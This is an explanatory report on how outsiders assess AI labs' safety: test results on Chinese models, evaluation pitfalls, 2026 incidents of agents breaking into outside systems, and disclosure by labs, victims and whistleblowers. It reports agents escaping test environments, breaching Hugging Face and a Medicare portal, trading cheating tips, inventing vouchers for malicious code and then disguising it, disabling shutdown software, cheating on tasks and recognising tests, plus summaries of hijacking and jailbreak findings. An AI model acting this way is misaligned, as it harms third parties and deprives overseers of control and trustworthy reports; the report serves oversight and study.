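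One of the two findings about safeguards concerns agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent reads while doing another task. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average about 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those based on leading American models. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. The ratio alone doesn't show how often agents were hijacked, since rates of 60% against 5% and 1.2% against 0.1% would both produce it.

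The other finding is about jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request to get round a model's refusals. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government summary of AISI's work, testers could bypass the safeguards of every system they had tried. But developers differ in how hard they make this, and R1-0528 did very badly by that measure.

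The rest of the study covered capability, price, popularity and politics. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model, and DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. CAISI listed both results with the safeguard failures as "shortcomings and risks", though neither shows how carefully DeepSeek guards against accidents.

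### Later reports, mostly on capability

CAISI next tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025. CAISI measured the model's abilities, popularity and political censorship but published no test of whether the model would refuse to help with an attack or a weapon.

CAISI's May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro covered only capability and cost, but it also offers a check on DeepSeek's honesty. By DeepSeek's own results, the model matched American models about two months old. CAISI (2026) tested it on nine benchmarks chosen before seeing any results, and found it level with an American model about eight months old. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a science test, so DeepSeek's figures may all be accurate, but it had picked tests on which the model did well. A company that publishes its own safety results can select tests in the same way.

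Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week later, before the weights were due to become public, the British and American governments published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The testers gave the model 41 known flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser and measured how far it got towards exploiting each one. It never reached the most serious stage, which would let an attacker take over the target. The best American models reached that stage on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The testers also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. It got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of its ten attempts.

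Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. This is the only finding that bears on Moonshot's precautions; the rest are about what the model can do. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure those models' full abilities, so this assessment can't show how much better the American safeguards would have done.

The report with the most evidence on safeguards is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), and its results are mixed:

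- The model refused most of 30 requests for help with hacking that had a clearly malicious purpose, even when testers used publicly known jailbreaks.
- It never refused during ten longer tasks that involved building exploits without an openly malicious purpose.
- It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI measured how willing and detailed the answers were, not whether they were correct.
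- No publicly known hijacking attack worked on it. It also withstood attacks designed specifically for it longer than other open models did, though not as long as closed American ones.

Z.ai had published no results of its own on safeguards or hijacking. A grader who concluded from this that the company had done nothing would probably have been wrong about hijacking and openly malicious requests, but closer to the truth about biology.

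| Report | Capability | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI on DeepSeek, September 2025 | Behind American models on almost every benchmark | Much weaker than American models |
| CAISI on Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Slightly better than DeepSeek V3.1 | No results |
| CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About eight months behind | No results |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Level with an American model six months older | Mixed |
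| AISI on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, July 2026 | Four to seven months behind in hacking | Rarely got in the testers' way |
| UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3, July 2026 | Well behind in hacking, but ahead of GLM-5.2 | Did not stop attempted attacks |

### From a weak model to a careless company

If a model helps with an attack whenever someone asks, its developer may have been careless, may have been worried about different dangers, or may have decided that refusals were pointless because users can remove them.

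For *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025), researchers tested the safety of DeepSeek's models alongside five others from Chinese developers, and DeepSeek-V3 came second to last among the standard models. Attacks on Tencent's Hunyuan model succeeded only 1.9% of the time on average. Chinese regulation cannot explain a gap that large, because all the developers work under the same national rules. The researchers suggested that DeepSeek's low-cost training might have neglected safety, but this is a guess that nobody could confirm from a model's answers alone.

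There is also good evidence that Chinese evaluators look for different hazards. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) covers discrimination, violation of values, commercial violations, infringement of rights, and security requirements for particular services. In July 2026 a research centre under China's industry ministry began recruiting partners for a new benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists the benchmark's six dimensions as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Help with hacking or weapons is not a dimension of its own, though it could be among the 31 specific risks the benchmark will cover. A developer that prepares its models for tests like these could do badly on CAISI's tests.

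CAISI found that the answers of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese, but only 7% in English. If Moonshot trained the model to do this, it knew how to control the model's answers and did so on the topics its government cared about most. But the model may have learned the official line from Chinese text, which would also explain why the effect is weaker in English.

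An observer who only wants to know whether a lab guards against its model helping with hacking doesn't need to know why the model doesn't refuse. The lab's precautions are poor even if it simply never considered hacking a hazard. The reason matters when the observer uses the result to guess at things they can't test. A lab that forgot about refusals may well have forgotten to monitor its own agents too, whereas a lab that deliberately chose against refusals may monitor its agents closely.

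How much a bad result should count against a developer also depends on whether the model is open. Suppose that 90% of careless open-weight developers release a model that will help with an attack, but so do 60% of careful ones, because they don't think refusals would last. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which raises the probability that a developer is careless from 30% to 39%. A closed developer has less of an excuse, because its safeguards stay in place. If 70% of careless closed developers and 10% of careful ones release such a model, the ratio is 7 and the probability rises to 75%. (These figures are invented.)

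A careful developer who thinks refusals are useless can still use many other safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) sorts the technical safeguards for open models into five stages, from choosing the training data to monitoring after release. For example, a developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data or test how the model behaves after someone has tampered with it. AISI reported in October 2026 that filtering the training data of open protein models worked well, but that the effects might not survive further training by users. The developer can also delay publishing the weights or never publish them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses that nobody can recall weights after release. Outsiders can therefore probably learn more about an open-weight developer from its decision to publish the weights than from its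 model's refusal rate.

Outsiders can test whether a model lacks dangerous skills even when it doesn't refuse, but a missing skill is weak evidence that the lab was careful. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3 may be bad at hacking because of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. An American official had accused Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, of distilling a model from Anthropic. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so Kimi K3 would have learned little about attacks from those answers. If so, Anthropic's precautions, rather than any of Moonshot's, partly explain why Kimi K3 is bad at hacking.

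### Conditions that change the result

When CAISI compared GLM-5.2's safeguards with those of American models, it left the American models' filters on, as ordinary customers would find them. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without adding filters, as a company that downloaded the model might. This is a fair way to measure the risk from a downloaded copy, but it doesn't account for any filters on Z.ai's own service. CAISI acknowledged that tests through that service could give different results, especially on safeguards.

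In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested the model once through Moonshot's service with a filter on and once through another company without one. Agarwal also turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning in the second test, so a difference between the two results could come from the filter, the reasoning or the other company's servers.

Some of the government results come from very few trials. Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. A model that refused a quarter of exploit-building tasks would still refuse none of ten about one time in 18, so GLM-5.2 might not be quite as compliant as its record of no refusals suggests. A model's score on the same benchmark can also vary. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on the Chrome flaws in early July, and the joint assessment gave it 24.4% two weeks later. A three-point gap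 between two models would therefore mean little, unlike the gap between Kimi K3's 32.2% and the American average of 76.2%.

Models can also cheat. CAISI caught OpenAI's GPT-5 looking up answers online in three attempts at a set of 40 hacking tasks, and AISI found cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, so testers have to read the records of what it did.

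A harder problem is that models increasingly recognise tests. Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, gave models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai fictional scenarios in which someone threatened their goals or planned to shut them down. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never noticing they were being tested to noticing nearly as often as American ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 noticed nearly 80% of the time.

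A model that behaves well only during tests would make its developer look more careful than it is. A model that treats a scenario as fictional may do things it would not do in real use, which could make its developer look less careful than it is. Testers therefore can't assume they know which way their results are skewed. They also can't easily hide who they are. When AISI put an agent in a closed test environment, the agent identified the institute and one of its staff.

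### Who publishes the results, and why

CAISI released its DeepSeek study with a statement from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, who said that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The tests showed that DeepSeek was behind, but CAISI had tested only one foreign company, too few to show that foreign AI in general is dangerous. President Trump's AI Action Plan had told CAISI to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models and assess the state of international competition, so its reports serve trade and foreign policy as well as safety.

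Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* quotes Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, as hoping that the study would win support for banning DeepSeek on government devices. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former State Department official went further, arguing that the United States should use tests as evidence for restricting Chinese models and should also "degrade" China's AI developers. The article, published after CAISI's mixed report on GLM-5.2, describes Chinese safeguards as "consistently weak".

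The same official says that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results went unpublished for months while the department's leaders hesitated. Even honest tests can give the public a biased picture if political leaders decide which results to publish. An outsider who reads only published reports can't tell how many reassuring or embarrassing results the department has withheld.

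Chinese readers have noticed these interests. In September 2026, the Chinese business site Huxiu carried a translation of a report in which the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called on the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release. In their preface to the translation, *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), Huxiu's editors dismissed the various "security threats" as a means of lobbying for the suppression of China. They have a point about how people use the findings, but that is no reason to think the measurements are wrong.

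CAISI seems not to have simply repeated the Secretary's position, since some of its results favored Chinese models. In 2025 it found DeepSeek's models more expensive to use than a comparable American one, but in 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than its American rival on five of seven benchmarks. That year it also found that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking well.

Evaluators with other interests also found DeepSeek's early models weak on safety. In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025) at two Spanish universities got unsafe answers from DeepSeek-R1 12% of the time and from OpenAI's o3-mini 1.2% of the time. They used a 70-billion-parameter version of R1, about a tenth the size of the full model, so their figures may not apply to the full version. Still, the researchers had little reason to favour either company, and *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of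 DeepSeek Models* found similar weaknesses with different questions.

The British institute's position differs from CAISI's. Until 2026 it had published tests only of American systems, according to the former official, who regards this as giving China a free pass. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that Britain should not copy any tighter American restrictions on Chinese AI. A British test that agrees with an American one is therefore stronger evidence than a second American test. However, the two institutes worked together on Kimi K3 and published one set of results, which counts as one piece of evidence.

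### Chinese tests of Chinese and American models

Chinese evaluators have also tested Chinese models, and some of the results are poor. In its July 2025 assessment, the state research institute CAICT rated two of the 15 models as high risk and only one as "controllable", the best of its four grades. ChinAI reports that CAICT also found that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model's harmful output rose by 200% under attack. CAICT and the Chinese company Ant Group found that 6% of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning involved sensitive categories.

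Companies register for CAICT's assessments, and CAICT issues certificates and publicises results. Companies that expect to do badly can choose not to register, so the published results may make Chinese models look safer than they are on average. CAICT keeps most results anonymous, which probably encourages weaker companies to take part.

Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 tests on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026. It used the public service and received no money or special access from DeepSeek. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the model did better than earlier V4 versions on several tests, including ones that gave it an opportunity for blackmail. But when warned that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. This fell to 2% when testers explicitly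 told it to allow the shutdown. In another test, it stopped a different agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. Fangcun warned that the model often seemed to realise it was being tested.

These tests are for loss of control, a hazard that Chinese regulators have addressed mostly through guidance. Outsiders learn the most about a company by comparing its successive models, as Fangcun did with DeepSeek's. Improvement on several tests at once suggests that DeepSeek was working on the problem, though it could also have come from a more capable model understanding its instructions better.

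Chinese researchers have also tested American models, which sometimes outperformed Chinese ones. *Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models* (2023) covered 15 models, and OpenAI's ChatGPT led in almost every category. Its main advantage was in resisting attacks on its instructions, but it had trouble with sensitive topics. Liu and colleagues assessed 13 models, five of them American, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, for a risk assessment that Shanghai AI Laboratory published in February 2026. They looked at hacking, manipulation, deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research. These risks are much closer to the ones that concern Western institutes than to those in the ministry's planned benchmark.

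A model's safety ranking can depend on the language of the test. *SafeDialBench* (2025) tested whether models could be led into unsafe answers over several turns of conversation in Chinese and English. OpenAI's o3-mini, which had done so well in the Spanish study, got the lowest scores on several of the Chinese-language measures, while a Moonshot model was among the leaders. When an American tests a Chinese model only in English, or a Chinese evaluator tests an American model only in Chinese, the results may mostly reflect which customers the developer had in mind.

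### Models that stay inside the company

Outsiders can run these tests only on released models, so a foreign tester can't query the ones a lab is still developing. The lab's staff may use such a model widely before anyone outside has finished testing it, as OpenAI disclosed about one of its own. An internal model may also be more capable than anything on sale, lack the filters that customers get, and have access to the company's code and computers, so its mistakes could do more harm.

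Tests of some released models give outsiders reason to worry about how labs use models internally. In September 2026, AISI found that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tampered with other people's software without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had. This suggests that OpenAI needs to watch its own agents closely, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI does so. AISI has also tested the monitoring systems that leading companies use on their internal models, which requires the companies' cooperation.

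DeepSeek's staff presumably use agents like the one that Fangcun tested. The staff may always tell these agents to accept a shutdown, or keep the shutdown software where no agent can reach it, or do neither. Because the weights of many DeepSeek models are public, another lab could download one and run it with much better or much worse precautions than DeepSeek's, but a test of the model would give the same score for both labs.

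## How AI incidents, leaks and staff accounts reach outsiders

Outsiders can't test the models that a lab keeps to itself, but they sometimes learn how the lab runs them when one causes trouble elsewhere. In 2026, AI agents from several companies repeatedly got into other people's computer systems, mostly during tests of the agents' hacking ability, and the companies eventually published accounts. Outsiders can use the dates in those accounts to work out how long each incident stayed hidden and who noticed it first.

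### The incidents of 2026

In the best-known incident, in July, OpenAI was testing unreleased models on hacking tasks in an environment it had tried to seal off from the internet. Agents found ways out, swapped information through unapproved channels, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its own security alert came on 19 July, and its staff connected the alert to Hugging Face the next day.

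OpenAI's public admission on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models entered the systems of real organisations. The prompts told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing contractor had left them connected. Anthropic found a fourth case in August.

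While Britain's AISI was testing other developers' models, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The report lists 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model.

An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Other OpenAI agents used a largely dormant German programming wiki to trade tips on cheating in their evaluations, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026). Fortune reported in October that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had entered another company's systems during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September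 that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

The delay in the table is the time from the best available date for the start of the incident to the first public account of the developer's or tester's role in it. A dash marks a missing detail.

| Incident | When it happened | When found | Who noticed first | When made public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems | January | August | Anthropic | 9 September | Over 7 months |
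| Three other Claude models enter the systems of three organisations | From April | 24 July | Anthropic | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| OpenAI agents take over pages of a German wiki | About two months, including June | June | The wiki's moderators | Early September | Over 2 months |
| OpenAI agent breaches Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | OpenAI | 24 September | 97 days |
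| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | From 11 July | By 16 July | Hugging Face | 16 July; OpenAI's part on 21 July | 10 days |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends police a false tip | July | Around September | Anthropic | 9 October | Over 2 months |
| Agents in an AISI test target real people | 25–28 July | 28 July | AISI and a software maintainer, at about the same time | 4 August | 10 days |
| Meta model enters a company's systems | — | — | — | August | — |
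| Google model enters three companies' systems | — | — | — | September | — |

### Who noticed first

The table covers nine incidents, excluding Meta and Google and counting Anthropic's four break-ins separately. Outsiders were the first to notice two of them. Hugging Face found intruders in its own systems, and the wiki's moderators were deleting the agents' pages in June while the agents were still looking for ways to continue.

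In the AISI case, the internal alert and a public challenge came close together. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless, so it was still active at that point. The challenge must therefore have come before the alert or within an hour after it.

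In the other six cases, the lab found the incident in its own records weeks or months later. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed a break-in. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, learned of its breach from OpenAI, and the false tip in Philadelphia had been marked as spam. Outsiders probably catch fewer than two in nine incidents, because an incident that neither side notices would not appear in a table like this one.

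The labs also had to search hard. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs and found three break-ins, which appeared in only six of the runs. Someone reading 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one. The review also missed a set of runs with internet access, so staff found the January case only while collecting records for METR. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

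Anthropic had reported no break-ins like these until late July, although the first had happened in January. An outsider who took the lack of reports as a sign of careful testing would have been wrong, and Anthropic's own staff could honestly have made the same mistake.

Counting published incidents is no better a way to rank labs. In September, OpenAI released six reports under a new disclosure policy (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The count rose steeply that autumn because OpenAI had searched its records and decided to publish, months after most of the incidents occurred.

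The incidents at different labs are not fully independent. One contractor, Irregular, built the test environments in all four of Anthropic's cases, and AAP reported that a misconfiguration by Irregular had also connected some OpenAI agents to the internet. Part of the fault therefore lay with one supplier, though Anthropic accepts that it could have checked the connections itself.

### How Australia found out

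The Medicare breach is the clearest example of a government learning about a foreign lab's accident from the lab itself. In November, an Australian minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them into a timeline.

Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then got some from the statistics portal of Australia's Medicare. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach during a review of "billions" of agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address where Services Australia receives security tips from the public, and nobody there dealt with the message for almost 36 hours. The agency's staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and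 the prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time.

Of the 97 days between the breach and the announcement, up to 54 passed before OpenAI found the breach, and at least 29 more before it told anyone in Australia. Another nine passed inside the Australian government, and five more before the public heard. The 54 days are evidence about OpenAI's monitoring, which did not catch the break-in when it happened. The 29 days are better evidence about its willingness to report. OpenAI may have spent some of that time working out exactly what the agent had done, but it could have sent a short warning before finishing its investigation.

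OpenAI was much quicker to notify the victim when the victim already knew. It told Hugging Face one day after its staff made the connection, and by then Hugging Face had gone public. It confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters had reported it. Anthropic notified its contractor and the organisations it could reach three days after finding the first three break-ins, though OpenAI's admission the week before had probably made disclosure easier. Anthropic was slower in Philadelphia, where the police called a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable". These are too few cases to establish either company's habits, but the time between finding an incident and telling the victim is a better measure of openness than the total delay, which also depends on how long the incident went unnoticed.

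Australia also relied on OpenAI for some of the facts. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal information. Albanese told the public that no personal information was "believed to have been accessed at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Services Australia could test the flaw and examine its own servers, but OpenAI held the record of what the agent had done and why. Hollingworth reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) that three other government systems might also have been compromised. OpenAI also had some control over the timing of the announcement, and the messages show that government staff worried it would announce the breach before they were ready.

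Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the slow disclosure, and the company later admitted to an Australian inquiry that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). The episode gives Australia mixed evidence about OpenAI's overall safety posture. A careless lab is more likely to let an unsupervised agent onto the internet, but less likely to search billions of old runs and tell a foreign government what it found. An observer who counts only the breach will judge OpenAI more harshly than a lab that never searched its old runs.

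### First accounts and later ones

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models' alignment (how well their conduct matches their developers' intentions). It also noted that its newest model had stopped once it realised the target was real. In September it withdrew much of this. After rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence, its researchers concluded that the models had played down signs that they were on the real internet and had pursued their task recklessly. The newest model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it carried on attacking in most of the reruns. Anthropic also mentioned in September that another model had deleted records, a fact missing from the July report.

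The corrections made Anthropic look worse, so they are more believable than the original reassurance. They suggest that outsiders should treat the explanation a lab gives in the first week as provisional, even when its dates and list of victims are accurate. AISI published an account of its own incident a week after discovering it, and in October published an analysis of why Mythos 5 behaved as it did.

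A lab might also exaggerate. Chatham House noted in July that a few cynics thought OpenAI had told a scare story about Hugging Face to advertise the power of its models. But Hugging Face had announced a break-in before OpenAI said anything, so the story did not depend on OpenAI's word alone.

### Why no Chinese company is in the table

The table draws mainly on English-language announcements, so it could miss a case that a company or newspaper reported only in Chinese. It also leaves out a known Chinese case that has no firm date. *Let It Flow*, a technical paper from the end of 2025 by a team linked to Alibaba, describes training an agent called ROME. A firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, and the researchers at first suspected an ordinary security breach. They then traced the traffic to the agent. Without being asked to, it had connected to an outside computer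 and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency.

The researchers described the incident in a short passage of a long paper about training methods. They were writing for other specialists, as the Soviet ecologists were when they wrote about contaminated deer, which makes their account more believable. Alibaba deserves credit because the firewall worked and the team published what it found, though it reflects poorly on the company that an agent in training could reach the internet.

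Chinese labs may have published fewer incidents because they have had fewer. Their models were four to seven months behind American ones at hacking in AISI's tests, so they may have been less able to break into anything. The earliest American case in the table dates from January, so if Chinese models reached the same ability four to seven months later, similar incidents would have started between May and August. If labs disclosed them as slowly as Anthropic did, some would not become public until 2027. But ability probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since Anthropic's models used only basic methods in the three break-ins it described in July, and ROME had already caused trouble in 2025.

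Chinese labs may also watch their agents less closely. Anthropic found its agents' break-ins only because another company's scandal prompted it to search, and a lab that has not done the same may sincerely believe it has nothing to report. Monitoring can fail even at a lab that takes it seriously. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced stronger measures at the end of August. The company tested its new monitors on the old incidents and found that those relying on the models' written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because that reasoning described everything as a simulation.

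Companies may also tell regulators but not the public, as has happened in Europe. The European Commission confirmed in September that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. Two members of the US Congress had meanwhile asked OpenAI whether there were other cases like Hugging Face, and one of them said the company had refused to answer. Chinese authorities could hold similar reports, although Chinese law's duties for AI companies mostly concern unlawful content.

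Finally, Chinese labs may know of incidents and tell nobody. They have an extra reason to keep quiet about a break-in abroad, because American officials who want to restrict Chinese models would use it as evidence.

The number of incidents that a lab publishes is roughly

published reports = incidents × share noticed × share published

Suppose a talkative lab has 20 incidents a year, notices half and publishes 80% of those, for a total of eight reports. The next table shows four ways another lab could publish far fewer. The figures are invented, and the last column assumes that incidents occur independently.

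| How the other lab differs | Incidents | Share noticed | Share published | Expected reports | Chance of none in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer incidents | 4 | 50% | 80% | 1.6 | 20% |
| Less monitoring | 20 | 10% | 80% | 1.6 | 20% |
| Less disclosure, or reports only to a regulator | 20 | 50% | 5% | 0.5 | 61% |
| Less monitoring and less disclosure | 20 | 10% | 5% | 0.1 | 90% |

A lab with a fifth of the usual number of incidents and a lab that does a fifth of the usual monitoring are equally likely to publish no incident reports, so an observer can't use the absence of reports to tell them apart. That absence is even weaker evidence if the lab seldom publishes anything.

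Victims are a better source because they can speak up whatever the lab's habits are. If Chinese agents had caused nine incidents like those in the first table, and outsiders had a two in nine chance of catching each, outsiders would have about a 10% chance of catching none. So if no foreign victim has come forward, that is some evidence that Chinese labs have caused fewer break-ins abroad. The evidence would be stronger if victims could reliably tell whose agent had attacked them. About half the accounts on the wiki had names that referred to OpenAI, but few intruders leave such clues, and almost anyone could run an agent on a downloaded Chinese model.

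A Chinese lab could settle much of this by searching its old runs as Anthropic did, letting an outsider check the method, and publishing the result. Outsiders would learn far more from that than from silence, even if the lab reported finding nothing.

### What staff and leaks have revealed

Outsiders can learn from logs and victims that an agent misbehaved, but they mostly depend on staff to learn who in the company knew. In the wiki case, unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known about the agents for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees. As Nolan relays the two statements, the denial does not quite contradict the employees' account, because the executives need not have been lawyers.

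Another source was a group of independent researchers who call themselves the Nightingale collective. They had examined the wiki's pages and counted more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. They found that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI had looked at the site. Anyone can put "OpenAI" in a username, and a reader can't check an anonymous employee's story, so each source would be fairly weak alone. Together they were much stronger because the researchers worked from the website, not from what the staff had said. OpenAI then confirmed that the agents were its own. Whether executives demanded silence is still the employees' word against the company's.

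Other leaks have matched official accounts. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cited people familiar with the Hugging Face investigation, who said that OpenAI did not notice the intrusion until well after it was contained. OpenAI's own timeline supports this, placing its first alert three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without waiting for approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft denied this, then confirmed it. Outsiders could not have learned of the skipped approval by testing the released model. The newspaper also reported that year, citing unnamed sources, that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal discussion forum in early 2023 and that OpenAI had told its staff but not the public. Although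 that incident was a theft rather than an accident with a model, it is evidence of how the company handled bad news that outsiders didn't know about.

Departures are harder to interpret. When Jan Leike resigned as co-head of OpenAI's long-term safety team in May 2024, he wrote that safety had taken a back seat to new products. His judgement was informed, because he had competed inside the company for staff and computing power, but he did not name any test that OpenAI had skipped. A researcher who leaves without giving a reason tells outsiders even less, because AI researchers often change employers and rival labs pay them well to do so.

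### Who is free to speak

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, often worth more than everything else they owned. The terms also forbade signers to mention that the promise existed. After Vox revealed the practice, OpenAI dropped it and released former staff from the promise. Before then, an outsider could easily have taken former employees' silence as a sign that they had no complaints.

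The law now protects some disclosures, but the protection depends on the country and on whom the employee tells:

- California's SB 53 protects employees who work on catastrophic risks when they report a serious danger to their managers, the state's attorney general or federal authorities. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel.
- EU law protects contractors as well as employees, and can cover a disclosure to the press if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent.
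- In Britain, a contract cannot stop a worker from making a disclosure that the whistleblowing law protects.
- In China, the central government called in 2019 for rewards and protection for insiders who report serious violations to the authorities. But an employee who gave internal safety records to foreigners could face prosecution under broad laws on state secrets and espionage.

These rules mostly help a government hear about labs in its own country. California's law does not list foreign governments among the protected recipients, so an OpenAI engineer who had warned Australia about Medicare in August could not have counted on its protection. A Chinese engineer would have taken a far greater risk by contacting AISI. The number of leaks from American and Chinese labs is therefore very weak evidence of which are more careful. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Nolan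 that the American transparency laws passed so far would not have required OpenAI to disclose its agents' incidents, which leaves staff and victims as the main check on what it chooses to publish.

### Motive and vantage point

A leaker may want to warn the public, win a lawsuit, help a new employer or settle a score. People have a reason to praise a lab if they still own shares in it, and a reason not to if it dismissed them. Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement even though he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. His refusal is evidence that he meant what he said, but not that his predictions about AI were right or that he had seen everything relevant.

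A source's motive matters less when others can check the claim. Microsoft could confirm or deny the test in India, and anybody could look at the wiki's edit history. Motive matters most for general judgments about a lab's culture, which journalists most like to quote.

A sincere employee can still be wrong because they see only part of what happens at the company. In late May, one OpenAI team saw an agent use an unauthorised message board and reach the internet against the rules. The managers who dealt with a related outage on 5 July did not know what this activity meant. They repaired the damaged system and let the hacking tests resume, and the agents reached Hugging Face within a week. On 6 July, one of those managers could honestly have told a reporter about an outage handled quickly, while a member of the other team could have described agents escaping their limits. An outsider who heard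 only one account would have needed to know the source's team, which unnamed sources seldom allow a newspaper to print.

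## Satellite images, chips, research output and interviews

Outsiders can study a lab without waiting for an incident or a leak. They can examine satellite images of its data centres, track its chip purchases, count its research papers and interview people who know it. Much of this evidence is easy to collect, but some of it is far more relevant than the rest to how the lab tests and supervises its models.

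### Data centres from above

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the size of AI data centres. According to its *Methodology*, it finds sites through news and satellite images, then combines the images with building permits and company statements. Cooling equipment is an important clue because AI chips produce so much heat that the equipment extends outside the building. Analysts count and measure the cooling units and fans, then convert the results into an estimate of electrical power. The researchers told TechSpot that these estimates can vary by up to a factor of two depending on fan speed.

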